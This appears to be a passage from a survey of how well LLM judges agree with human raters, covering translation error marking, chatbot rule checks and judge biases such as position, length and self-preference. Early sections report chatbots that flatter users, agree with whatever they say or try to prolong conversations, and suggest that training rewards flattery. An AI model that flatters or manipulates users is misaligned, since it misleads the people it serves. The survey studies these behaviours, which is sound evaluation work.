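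On 90 replies, the judge's kappa with human annotators was 0.71, compared with 0.76 between two people. In a second study with 180 new replies, the kappa between people was 0.73. Three LLM judges with the same rubric agreed less with people, with kappas of 0.65 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.44 for GPT-5.4. Claude had an advantage because the researchers had revised the rubric until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading of the rules. A team that switches judges should therefore check the new one against people, even if the rubric stays the same.

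The choice of judge hardly affected the ranking of chatbots. The three judges each ranked the 26 chatbots and three variants of one of them, and the Spearman correlation between any two rankings was at least 0.96. But GPT-5.4 reported a higher rate of violations than Claude for every entry, by 2 to 13 percentage points. Whether a company meets a promise to keep violations below 20% could therefore depend on which of these two judges is used.

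Agreement also depended on the rule:

| Rule against | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 and a person | Gemini 3.1 Pro and a person | GPT-5.4 and a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing personal information | 95% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Expressing emotions | 85% | 92.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Agreeing with whatever the user says | 80% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Trying to prolong the conversation | 95% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 57.5% |
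| Flattery | 90% | 70% | 65% | 65% |

With 20 replies for each rule, a difference of 10 points could easily be chance, but larger gaps are more informative. All the judges did well on claims to have a sister or a favourite café, which are easy to point to in the text. Whether a closing question is helpful or an attempt to keep the user talking depends on how much the user wanted, and GPT-5.4 in particular judged this differently from the human annotators.

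Medicine shows a similar contrast. In a 2025 study, Annalisa Szymanski and colleagues asked experts in dietetics and mental health which of two chatbot answers they preferred overall. An LLM judge agreed with the experts 68% of the time on dietetics and 64% on mental health, somewhat less often than the experts agreed with each other. In HealthBench, a medical test that Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released the same year, the judge instead decides whether an answer meets particular criteria that physicians wrote. GPT-4.1 matched physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did in five of seven themes. The studies used different models and tasks, so the form of the question may not explain the whole difference. But HealthBench does show that an LLM judge can match experts when experts have written the criteria.

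Creative writing is harder to break down into criteria. In *Art or Artifice?*, experts answered 14 yes-or-no questions about each story and agreed with each other moderately well (a kappa of about 0.4). None of the LLMs' answers correlated positively with the experts'. Those models were from 2023, and later ones have done better in some tests. In 2025, Daniel Fein and colleagues tested whether LLMs could pick which of two Reddit stories had received more votes from readers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right 73% of the time.

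Popularity with Reddit users differs from quality as judged by professional writers. Also in 2025, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues combined several sets of writing judgments, many of them from experts, and found that leading LLMs barely beat chance at matching them. A model they trained for the task reached 74%. Since a model could learn patterns in the judgments, random differences in taste can't fully explain the general LLMs' poor results.

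### Less common languages

In *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) tested LLM judges on tasks other than translation. People and LLMs used the same instructions and 1-to-7 scale to score answers to open-ended questions in 10 languages and summaries of product and restaurant reviews. The reviews were often in a different language from the summary.

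As in translation, the judges were much better at ranking systems than at judging single outputs. On open-ended answers, Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 ordered 95% of system pairs the same way people did, but when comparing two answers to the same question, they agreed with people only 56–57% of the time. On summaries, the best judges reached 91% at system level and about 51% at item level. Some small models ranked systems little better than chance.

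GPT-4.1 gave perfect scores to almost every summary from several of the systems, so its scores couldn't separate good summaries from excellent ones. The organisers suspect that the judges may have ranked systems well partly because of incidental features of the text rather than the criteria in the rubric. If so, a judge could misjudge a new system whose text lacks those features.

For the languages with the least data, Bhojpuri (spoken in India and Nepal) and Maasai (spoken in Kenya and Tanzania), the organisers used a variant of chrF to rank translations automatically. They left out LLM judges and trained measures because nobody had established that these newer methods work for the two languages.

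Lavie and colleagues looked at the worst translations, those to which an annotator gave fewer than 10 points out of 100. They used F1 to measure how well a second person and the automatic raters could pick them out:

| Translation from English into | Second person | Claude 4 | GPT-4.1 | Control that sees only the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 77% | 84% | 76% |
| Serbian | 86% | 73% | 74% | 8% |
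| Bhojpuri | 78% | 61% | 39% | 18% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 49% | 54% | 26% |
| Estonian | 24% | 19% | 23% | 14% |
| Russian | 13% | 16% | 15% | 13% |

The control's score shows how well a rater can do without reading the translations. More than half of the Egyptian Arabic translations were bad enough to reject, so a rater could score 76% by rejecting all of them. Claude 4's 77% is therefore almost no evidence that it can judge those translations, though its 73% for Serbian does show that it can judge Serbian ones.

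In the first three languages, many systems wrote in the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, or Latin letters instead of Serbian Cyrillic. People treated these as complete failures, but the LLM judges often did not. A shortage of training data may explain the poor results for Bhojpuri, but it is less convincing for Arabic. The judges also did as well as the second person on Icelandic, which has only a few hundred thousand speakers. For Egyptian Arabic, the judges may have recognised a fluent Arabic translation and given too little weight to the dialect.

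### An unfamiliar subject

*Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) found that measures trained on human scores got much worse on biomedical texts, a subject missing from their training data. But studies of this kind often change the annotators or the translation systems along with the subject. Agreement may also fall because the new texts are harder for people to judge.

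*Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) used the same translation systems and annotators across English news, medical documents and logs that shift workers had written in chemical and pharmaceutical plants. The logs are full of jargon and abbreviations, and because they belong to a company, the automatic raters are unlikely to have seen them in training. Six systems translated the texts into German, Korean and Chinese, and at least two people annotated each translation. The researchers tested several trained measures and one LLM judge, GPT-4o with a version of the GEMBA prompt.

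The new subjects seemed to make little difference to how well the automatic raters judged single translations. The trained measures did about as well on the chemical logs as on news, and the LLM judge stayed at 0.47–0.48 for German and Korean on all three kinds of text. But two people reached the same verdict on only 55% of pairs of German news translations. Some automatic raters looked as good as people because the individual human scores contained so much random error.

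Schmidt and colleagues then reduced this error by averaging the scores of several annotators. Agreement between two pairs of annotators was 0.66 on news and 0.63 on medical texts, about 0.10 higher than between two individuals. The automatic raters' average agreement with people rose by 0.06 on news but by only 0.03 on medical texts. Averaging the scores of four automatic raters didn't help meaningfully, which suggests that they tend to make the same mistakes.

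At system level, agreement between people on the chemical logs was 0.96 or higher, while the automatic raters mostly scored between 0.78 and 0.87. On news, the automatic raters had been close to human level.

The change of subject affected the LLM judge less than the trained measures. On medical documents, the judge's system-level agreement with people stayed at 0.85–0.91, about as high as agreement between people, while the trained measures mostly agreed less well. On the chemical logs, the conventional trained measures scored translations much lower than people did (by 0.37 standard deviations), whereas the LLM judge's scores were neither consistently lower nor consistently higher than people's. Schmidt and colleagues therefore recommend LLM judges for comparing quality across subjects.

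The LLM judge was still unreliable on the chemical logs. In German, it overrated an open-source system that people ranked well below two commercial ones, though the trained measures overrated it more. On single translations, it did no better than a control program that never saw the source, and it beat the control only when the researchers averaged the scores of about six texts at a time. The test used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models may handle more of the jargon.

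### What predicts agreement

The clearest pattern in these studies is that LLM judges match people better when the difference in quality is large. This explains why agreement in MT-Bench was higher for pairs of chatbots that differed more in quality. It also helps explain the better results at system level, where averaging also reduces random errors.

Agreement also tends to be higher when a rater can settle the question by pointing to something in the text, such as an invented sister or a missing piece of medical advice. Overall preferences and literary quality leave more room for different standards. But LLM judges can differ from people even when a question has a clear answer. In the study by Thakur and colleagues, people agreed almost perfectly on whether trivia answers were right or wrong. Only the largest of the 13 LLM judges came reasonably close to the human judgments, and even the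 best gave models scores up to 5 points away from the human ones.

High agreement between people doesn't guarantee that an LLM judge will agree with them, so two people agreeing on a small sample is not enough evidence to hand the task to an LLM. In the *EUDAIMONIA* study, two people agreed on 90% of the replies when judging flattery, while the three LLM judges agreed with people on only 65–70%. Across all nine rules, the correlation between how often two people agreed and how often Claude agreed with people is only about 0.4.

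The LLM judges were also consistent about flattery. Over the full set of replies, it was one of the three rules on which they agreed most with each other, with a kappa of at least 0.68 for every pair. The human sample for this rule was small, but most likely the judges share a standard for excessive praise that differs from people's. Training could explain this, since people tend to reward chatbots for flattering them, and a model that has learned to flatter may treat flattery as normal. The Egyptian Arabic translations also fit the idea of differing standards, because people there shared a strict standard about dialect that the judges didn't apply. In cases like these, adding more LLM judges would make the verdict look more certain without bringing it closer to the human one.

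## How well LLMs find and classify individual errors

When an LLM judge and a person give the same summary different scores, a developer can't tell why from the scores alone. If both also mark the errors, the developer can see whether the judge missed an error, flagged a correct phrase or chose a different severity. But this comparison depends on the accuracy of the human marks, and people miss many errors too.

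### Seventy language pairs and four LLMs

In October 2026, Almaghout and colleagues at Apple published a broad comparison of human and LLM annotation. They used three sets of translations, mostly of long texts:

| Dataset | Language pairs | Protocol | Rounds of human annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT23 | 2 | MQM | 3 |
| Web pages | 70 | MQM | 2 |
| WMT25 | 14 | ESA | 2 |

The LLMs were Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open models, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. They received an adapted version of the annotators' guidelines without worked examples. The researchers switched off reasoning for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it to low for GPT-OSS. Stronger models were available by then, so the results apply to fairly cheap judges with a plain prompt. The models' training data may have included the WMT23 annotations, but not the web-page set, which Apple has never released.

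For scores and error counts, the researchers used a leave-one-out method. With three human rounds A, B and C, they replaced A with the LLM and computed Krippendorff's alpha for the LLM, B and C. They did the same for B and C, averaged the three results, and compared this average with the alpha for the three human rounds. This slightly overstates how closely the LLM matches the human annotators, because each group of three still contains a pair of people. With two human rounds, this doesn't happen because each group contains only the LLM and one person. For error spans, they computed F1 for each pair of annotators and averaged the results.

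On the WMT23 translations, the span F1 scores were:

| What has to match | Two people | Gemini | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location only (one shared character) | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Location, and both call it major | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Location, and both call it minor | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Location and category: mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
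| Location and category: omission | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Location and category: punctuation | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Location and category: awkward style | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Location and category: grammar | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

Three of the four LLMs came close to people on major errors, but all four did about half as well as people or worse on minor ones. Gemini showed the same contrast on the web-page set. Its F1 was 0.24 for major errors and 0.19 for minor errors, compared with 0.20 and 0.27 between two people. Poor performance on minor errors matters most when judging good translation systems, whose outputs may differ only in such errors.

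The weakness on punctuation hardly affects MQM scores, because the penalty for a minor punctuation error is only 0.1 points. It would matter to a publisher who wants the judge to proofread.

Scores for rare categories are harder to interpret. All four LLMs scored zero on currency formats in the WMT23 data, but people scored only 0.04, so there was almost no human agreement to match. The web-page set is more informative because people agreed more on these categories. They reached 0.23 on currency formats, 0.25 on dates and 0.22 on times, while no LLM got above 0.13 on any of them. The researchers suggest that such errors are rare in the models' training data. A judge may also overlook a date in the wrong format because its meaning is still clear.

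LLMs seem to have more trouble finding errors than classifying them. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026), which describes a system for finding errors in dialectal Arabic translations, reports that missed errors and marks that matched no annotated error were much more common than correctly located errors with the wrong category.

### Where an LLM matches people

Gemini often did as well as people at giving MQM scores to whole texts, but DeepSeek usually did worse. Gemini's agreement with people was significantly higher than people's agreement with each other on 25 of the 70 language pairs, and significantly lower on 7. DeepSeek's was significantly higher on 3 and significantly lower on 55.

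But 20 of Gemini's 25 successes were on pairs that don't include English, where human annotators agreed with each other poorly. On English–Hindi and English–Thai, the alpha between the two human rounds was close to zero or negative, and Gemini agreed with one round far better than with the other. Something probably went wrong in one of the rounds. An LLM can therefore help a team find faulty human annotation, but beating an unreliable human baseline doesn't show that it can replace people. The lack of a significant difference on the other 38 pairs doesn't prove that Gemini equals people either, because a real gap could have gone undetected with at most 200 texts per pair.

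People did better with ESA. Across 44 combinations of language pair and text type in the WMT25 data, Gemini's agreement with people was significantly higher than agreement between people in 8 and lower in 20. Almaghout and colleagues suggest that people are more consistent when they enter a score directly. Agreement between people may also look too high because the same person may sometimes have made both annotations of a WMT25 translation. Perrella and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the two came from different people.

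The LLMs clearly failed on Egyptian Arabic here too. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic. The prompt told the LLMs to give 0 to a translation in the wrong language variant, but they scored these translations highly, so the written rule was evidently not enough to make them apply the human standard.

### WMT's competitions

WMT's 2025 competition included a task on marking error spans and severities. Lavie and colleagues report these results, averaged over language pairs:

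| Annotator | Method | Character F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | ESA | 47% |
| GemSpanEval | Gemma 3 27B, trained on earlier MQM annotations | 13% |
| xCOMET-XXL | Smaller trained model, used as a baseline | 13% |
| AIP | OpenAI reasoning models that put tags around errors | 12% |
| AutoLQA | GPT-4o-mini, trained on earlier annotations | 9% |

The human average should be interpreted with caution, although the gap between people and LLMs looks very large. The 14 human results the organisers list by language pair average 40%, not 47%, and range from 12% for Japanese and Chinese to 93% for Maasai. On Japanese, AIP reached 10%, only two points below the second person.

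The scoring rule helps explain this range. It counts the characters that two annotators both marked, with half credit if the severities differ, so long errors count for more than short ones. Suppose a person marks one untranslated sentence of 200 characters and five wrong words of 6 characters each. A judge that finds the five words but misses the sentence has a recall of 83% by errors (5 of 6) but only 13% by characters (30 of 230). In Maasai, annotators often marked entire segments as wrong. Two people who mark the same entire segment agree on hundreds of characters, and a judge that marks nothing in it gets no credit for them.

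This is one reason why the 9–13% from WMT25 can't be compared directly with the 39–44% from the Apple study's WMT23 results. The Apple study counted any shared character as a full match and ignored severity. The languages, annotation protocols and models also differed. Almaghout and colleagues scored their own four models on the WMT25 data both ways, which gives a better idea of how much the matching rule matters. The LLMs' F1 was 0.30 or 0.31 when one shared character counted as a match, but 0.16–0.18 when the score was based on the number of overlapping characters. Human agreement fell only from 0.45 to 0.43, probably because many of the annotators' marks covered whole segments.

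For 2026, WMT adopted a version of the partial-credit rule, which removes the advantage of long spans. It also weights errors by severity, with 1 for a major error and 0.25 for a minor one. In the library summary, a judge that found the minor error "visitor" but missed the major error "in May" would have a recall of 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%, instead of 50%. Matched spans lose some credit if the severities differ. WMT also introduced a separate task of detecting error-free translations, which a publisher could release without further checks. In the Apple study, people agreed poorly on which long translations were error-free, with an F1 of 0.10 on the WMT23 data and 0.18 on the web pages.

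### One set of marks, several scores

A judge can find every error and still give the reader little help by marking too much text around each one. The library summary from earlier reads, "On Tuesday the council voted to close the Elm Street library in May. It had 4,000 visitor last year." A person marks "in May" and "visitor". One judge marks each sentence in full, and another marks "May" and "visitor".

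| What counts as a match | F1 for whole sentences | F1 for "May" and "visitor" |
|---|---|---|
| At least one shared character | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Any overlap, with partial credit for each span | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Shared characters, counted over the whole text | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| Same first and last character | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The one-shared-character rule gives both judges a perfect score, although the first has only shown that each sentence contains a problem somewhere. That may be enough for an editor who will reread the sentence anyway, but not for a program that corrects only the marked words.

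The choice of matching rule can also change which judge ranks first. When Perrella and colleagues re-ranked 13 systems on the MQM part of the WMT25 data, AIP's secondary entry came first under exact matching and 12th under WMT's character-based rule. In the English–Russian study by Popov and colleagues, the order of two newer models also depended on the rule. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost level, at 0.47 and 0.48, when one shared character was enough for a match. Gemini led by 0.40 to 0.37 with partial credit, but Claude led by 0.54 to 0.52 when another LLM decided which marks described the same error.

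With partial credit, Claude's precision fell from 47% to 31%, but its recall fell only from 48% to 46%. This suggests that when Claude found an expert's error, it usually marked nearly all of the expert's span plus a good deal of the surrounding text. A team could correct this by asking for shorter spans, but a judge that looks in the wrong places needs a different fix.

Developers can also raise a system's score by adjusting its error spans to suit the scorer. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* reports that widening the spans raised its system's score by 0.0090 under a competition's official scorer, which partly counts shared characters, but by only 0.0019 under partial-credit scoring. So most of the apparent improvement came from the scoring rule.

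### Stronger models and better prompts

The study by Popov and colleagues also appeared in October 2026 and reached a much more favourable conclusion about LLMs. Because three professionals had marked each of the English–Russian translations, the researchers could score one expert against the other two in exactly the same way as the judges:

| Annotator | Experts' errors found | Experts' major errors found | Marks that matched | Span F1 |
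|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 47% | 65% | 44% | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 75% | 46% | 0.49 |
| Panel of three LLMs | 60% | 82% | 46% | 0.52 |
| In-house evaluator, one translation at a time | 32% | 50% | 46% | 0.38 |
| WMT's own annotator | 12% | 27% | 62% | 0.21 |

GPT-5.4 and the panel found more of the experts' errors than another expert did, without a higher share of unmatched marks. These judges were newer than those in the Apple study, and their prompts included worked examples that experts had prepared under the same guidelines. The comparison counted two marks as a match if they shared at least one character, so it is stronger evidence that the judges found the right places than that they marked the right words.

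Three research teams have compared people with LLMs on the WMT23 annotations for English–German and Chinese–English. Their average F1 scores for the two pairs are:

| Study | What counts as a match | People | LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almaghout and colleagues | One shared character | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Popov and colleagues | One shared character, with each span matched at most once | 0.39 | 0.45 |
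| Perrella and colleagues | Partial credit, with each span matched at most once | 0.38–0.40 | 0.29–0.36 |

LLMs score lower than people in the first and third studies and higher in the second, partly because the second study used the strongest models and the most carefully developed prompt. But the human score also varies, from 0.38 to 0.51, although all three teams drew on the same annotations. The first study let one long span match several short ones, which could raise its human score. The choice of texts probably matters too, since the second study used a sample of 450 translations for each language pair. People and LLMs can therefore be compared fairly only within each row, and the scores can't show how much LLMs have improved from one study to the next.

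The gap between LLMs and human annotators also depends on the language. In the study by Perrella and colleagues, the best LLM scored 0.40 on Chinese–English, while the two human annotators scored 0.40 and 0.42. On English–German, it scored 0.32, while the annotators scored 0.37 and 0.38. The available evidence suggests that the best LLM judges now locate errors about as well as a professional in some widely used languages, but it doesn't support the same conclusion for cheaper models, or for languages and dialects with less training data.

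### Data reports, propaganda and hotel summaries

Translation has the most data, but span annotation also works for other texts. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner and colleagues compared LLMs with skilled human annotators on translation errors, errors in texts generated from data, and propaganda techniques in news articles. The LLMs agreed moderately with the annotators, and in some settings about as much as the annotators agreed with each other. On translations, though, the annotators agreed more with each other than with the LLMs. Reasoning models did better than non-reasoning models.

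A judge can check a temperature in a weather report against the data, but it has to interpret the author's purpose to decide whether a phrase is an appeal to fear. As with translation, a team should look at the results for its own kind of text and error categories before relying on an average.

In 2025, Patrícia Schmidtová, Ondřej Dušek and Saad Mahamood got less encouraging results with real-world summaries, which were short LLM-written descriptions of hotels' attractive features. They had people mark and classify the errors, then tested several kinds of automatic evaluator. The LLM judges were unreliable because they tended to mark far too few errors or far too many. Simple measures often beat more complex methods, and word overlap had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the human judgments. Word overlap probably works well here because a hotel summary that stays close to its source is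 unlikely to contain invented details. It would work poorly for summaries that rephrase freely.

LLM judges also over-mark translations. In the English–Russian study, DeepSeek-V3.2 marked more than twice as many errors per text as an expert, and only 17% of its marks matched an expert's. A judge like this can still find many of the real errors (42% in this case), but someone has to check its marks to pick them out.

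### Mistakes by the LLM and errors that people missed

If an LLM judge marks a phrase that the human annotator did not, the usual scoring counts it as a false alarm, even though the annotator sometimes missed a real error. In the English–Russian study, WMT's annotators found only 12% of the errors that experts marked, yet researchers commonly test LLM judges against WMT's annotations.

Even an expert would score poorly against reference annotations that miss so many errors. In the earlier English–Russian comparison of annotators, WMT's annotators marked 0.65 errors per segment and professional translators marked 4.66. Even if the professionals had found every error that WMT's annotators marked, only 14% of their marks (0.65 / 4.66) would have matched, so their F1 could not have exceeded 0.25.

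LLMs also seem to score lower when the human annotations they are compared with are incomplete. With the same prompt and examples, 46% of GPT-5.4's marks matched an expert's on the English–Russian texts, but only 11–22% matched on three WMT25 language pairs with ESA annotations. The languages differ, so gaps in the human annotation may not explain the whole drop. But because of those gaps, a precision of 11% is weak evidence that the other 89% of the marks are wrong.

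Experts who mark far more errors still disagree. In one dataset, more than half of one expert's marks had no match in another's, and 57% of all marks concerned fluency. One translator may flag a slightly stiff phrase that another considers acceptable, without either being clearly wrong.

Agreement among people helps to separate these cases. When people agree with each other but not with the LLM, the LLM is probably missing something or applying a different standard. Punctuation errors fit this pattern, since people reached an F1 of 0.28 and no LLM got above 0.06. For awkward style, people reached only 0.19, so a low LLM score is much weaker evidence of who is right.

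The surest way to find out whether a disputed mark is a real error is to have someone check it. In studies by Riley and colleagues and by Vilém Zouhar, Tom Kocmi and Mrinmaya Sachan, people who started from automatic marks found errors that they would otherwise have missed. In the second study, annotators marked 1.6 errors per segment with AI help and 0.5 without it. These results suggest that many of the marks made only by LLMs are real errors, but people may also accept a doubtful suggestion because it is already on the screen. Kasner and colleagues reviewed samples of marks by hand and found that LLMs made mistakes about as often as human annotators did.

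A fairer check would have experts review the marks made only by the LLM and those made only by a human, mixed together, without knowing which is which. Suppose a judge makes 100 marks, 45 of which match a person's, and the experts accept 30 of the other 55. Counting those 30 as correct raises the judge's precision from 45% to 75%. The review may also show that some of the errors the judge "missed" are not errors.

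Asking other LLMs to check the marks is cheaper but much less reliable. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* tested whether agreement between models could separate marks that matched the human annotation from marks that didn't. Given one mark of each kind, the matching one had more support from other models only 70–74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement between models also can't reveal an error that none of them marked.

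## Biases and inconsistent verdicts in LLM judges

Some disagreement between LLM judges and people has nothing to do with the quality of the text. A judge may favour a summary because it came first in the prompt, or because the judge's own model wrote it. These errors are biases because they shift verdicts in the same direction across many texts. A judge can also be inconsistent without being biased, if its verdict on the same text changes between runs. Human raters have biases too, such as trusting confident writing, but few studies have tested people and LLMs for bias in the same way.

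### Position

Position bias is the tendency to favour a response because of its place in the prompt. The order-swap test exposes it by showing the judge every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of summaries from Systems A and B in this way:

| Verdicts in the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same summary wins both times | 60 |
| Whichever summary comes first wins both times | 30 |
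| Whichever summary comes second wins both times | 10 |

If the systems are equally good, each should win about 30 of the 60 pairs with a stable verdict. But a team that judged each pair only once, always with System A first, would also count the 30 pairs on which the judge picks whichever output comes first as wins for A, giving it 60% of the comparisons.

The flip rate, the share of pairs on which the winner changes with the order, is 40% here. The judge chose the first slot in 120 of its 200 verdicts, 10 percentage points more than an even split. If the 40 pairs with changed verdicts had split evenly, with 20 favoring each slot, the flip rate would be the same but the judge would have no overall preference for either slot, so a team needs both figures.

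A flip rate above 50% shows that order matters. A judge that ignores the order but is unsure picks a particular summary with some probability p each time, so its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four families of older open models and found that the winner changed on 55.4% of pairs when the order was swapped. The judges chose the first summary 77.8% of the time, which implies that when the winner changed, they had nearly always picked whichever summary came first.

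Flip rates vary widely among small models. On 1,120 pairs of answers, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B. Some larger models from 2026 have flip rates below 4% on easier material.

The direction of the bias also varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) counts the pairs of news summaries on which a judge's two verdicts conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second both times on 794 of 908 such pairs, and whichever came first both times on only one. GPT-4o-mini chose the second both times on 273 of 329 pairs and the first on 27. A team therefore can't assume that the first response has the advantage, and should run the test on its own texts. These should preferably include some pairs of similar quality, because position bias is strongest on such pairs, according to *Reward Modeling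 for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

Judging both orders also corrects the bias if the team records a tie whenever the verdicts conflict. In the example, each system would win 30 pairs and tie 40, giving the correct rate of 50%. This doubles the number of calls and, as Awuni and colleagues point out, discards any real preference the judge had on the conflicting pairs. Judging each pair once in random order takes half as many calls and removes the bias from a system's average, but single verdicts remain unreliable.

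*DIAL* (2026) describes other methods that correct individual verdicts afterwards or train the judge to be consistent. J1, the reasoning judge introduced earlier, was trained with a reward for reaching the same verdict in both orders.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shows that a pointwise judge can also favour a score because of its place in the rubric's list of options. The remedy is to run the rubric with the options in several orders and combine the results. The order of the criteria in a prompt can affect scores too.

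An order-swap test can also include a known right answer. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) pairs a good reference response with a damaged copy, made for example by cutting off the ending, changing numbers or removing names. The judge should prefer the original in either order, and nobody has to label anything. The method assumes that each edit makes the text worse, but some edits may not, such as shuffling the sentences of a simple list.

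KC tried this with one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, in four languages:

| Language | Original preferred | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84% | 67% |
| English | 82% | 63% |
| Arabic | 77% | 64% |
| Swahili | 66% | 48% |

In Swahili, the judge's verdict changed with the order of the responses on more than half the items, but the original won only 8 percentage points less often when shown first than when shown second. Most of the changes cancelled out, so the judge was highly inconsistent but did not strongly favor either position. The test used only ten reference responses per language, too few to rank the languages precisely.

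### Length

Length bias, or verbosity bias, means giving a text credit for extra words that add nothing. One test correlates the difference in length between two responses with the judge's choice. In Norman and colleagues' study, this correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, so length had almost no linear relationship with the verdict.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found a much stronger relationship. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then each model ranked all eight answers to every question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places, even after controlling for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer.

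This doesn't prove that the judges rewarded padding, because a longer medical answer may be more complete, and completeness was one of the five criteria in the prompt. Norman and colleagues used a different prompt and mostly general questions, and they warn against assuming that length bias has disappeared in other settings.

Padding tests separate the effect of length from that of content. *BabelJudge* includes copies that repeat some of the original's sentences, so the longer version is the worse one. The Qwen judge chose the padded copy in 3 of 40 comparisons in English and 10 of 40 in Hindi. Ansari and colleagues describe a cruder test from a 2026 study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, in which long medical answers still got high scores even when paired with unrelated questions.

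In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues proposed a statistical correction for length bias in AlpacaEval, an automatic ranking of chatbots. They estimated how much response length affected the judge's choices, then calculated each chatbot's win rate as if the responses were equally long. This raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. But such a correction can remove credit for useful detail, so it suits tasks where length and quality are largely unrelated.

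### The judge's own text

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model. It is hard to measure because a strong model's text may be better. If Claude Opus 5 chooses its own answer 99% of the time, the reason may be bias or the quality of its answers.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 disproportionately favoured their own summaries. When the researchers trained models to be better or worse at recognising their own text, self-preference rose or fell with that ability. This suggested that judges favour a text because they recognise it as theirs.

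Later studies tried harder to separate bias from merit. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) subtract an independent "gold" score from the score a judge gives its own response. If the judge gives itself 4.5 and the gold score is 4, the bias is 0.5. The result depends on how good the gold scores are.

Another approach is to compare only responses of equal quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had two outside LLMs score responses out of 10 and treated scores within 0.25 of each other as equal. They counted how often each of 20 models chose its own response whichever response was shown first. They then subtracted how often it chose a particular response in both orders when other models had written both. LongCat-Flash-Chat, for example, chose its own response in 74% of pairs, and a particular response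 in 43% of pairs written by other models, a bias of 31 percentage points.

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own text, nine favoured other models' text and three showed no clear preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own text, at 23 points. However, the two LLMs that set the quality scores differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the gap allowed between "equal" texts, so some pairs labelled equal probably differed in quality. On deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal label 80% of the time.

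Ansari and colleagues instead kept the answer fixed and changed the judge. They compared the place a judge gave its own answer with the average place that the other seven judges gave the same answer, without showing who wrote it. Their published win rates and bias figures imply these averages for six of the eight judges:

| Judge | Average place for its own answers | Average place from the other judges | Difference |
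|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.74 | 4.68 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.44 | 3.66 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.84 | 4.08 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.04 | 2.01 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.81 | 4.46 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.68 | 7.00 | 0.32 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. Qwen 3.8 27B showed this bias even though it ranked its own answers near the bottom, and a simple count of wins would not have shown it. Claude Opus 5's figure is almost as high as it could be, because the other judges already placed its answers second on average, which left only about one place to gain.

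GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers raw scores 0.75 points lower, out of 5, than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. A strict judge can give its own answers low scores and other answers even lower ones, so ranks are better evidence of whether a judge favors its own answers.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, raise a different objection to earlier measurements. A model that gets a question wrong may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right, so it will sometimes choose its own wrong answer by guessing. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked how often the judge chose the replacement.

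On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average 65% chance of being better than a correct answer, compared with 42% for other models' wrong answers. Only the 23-point difference counts as self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, subtracting the baseline for other models' wrong answers left only about a tenth of the self-preference that earlier methods measured.

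Roytburg and colleagues also repeated Panickssery and colleagues' news summary experiment. On one set of articles, GPT-4 gave weaker summaries a 49% chance of winning when it had written them and 67% when other models had, the opposite of self-preference. This comparison covered only 59 summaries, and another LLM labeled which were weaker.

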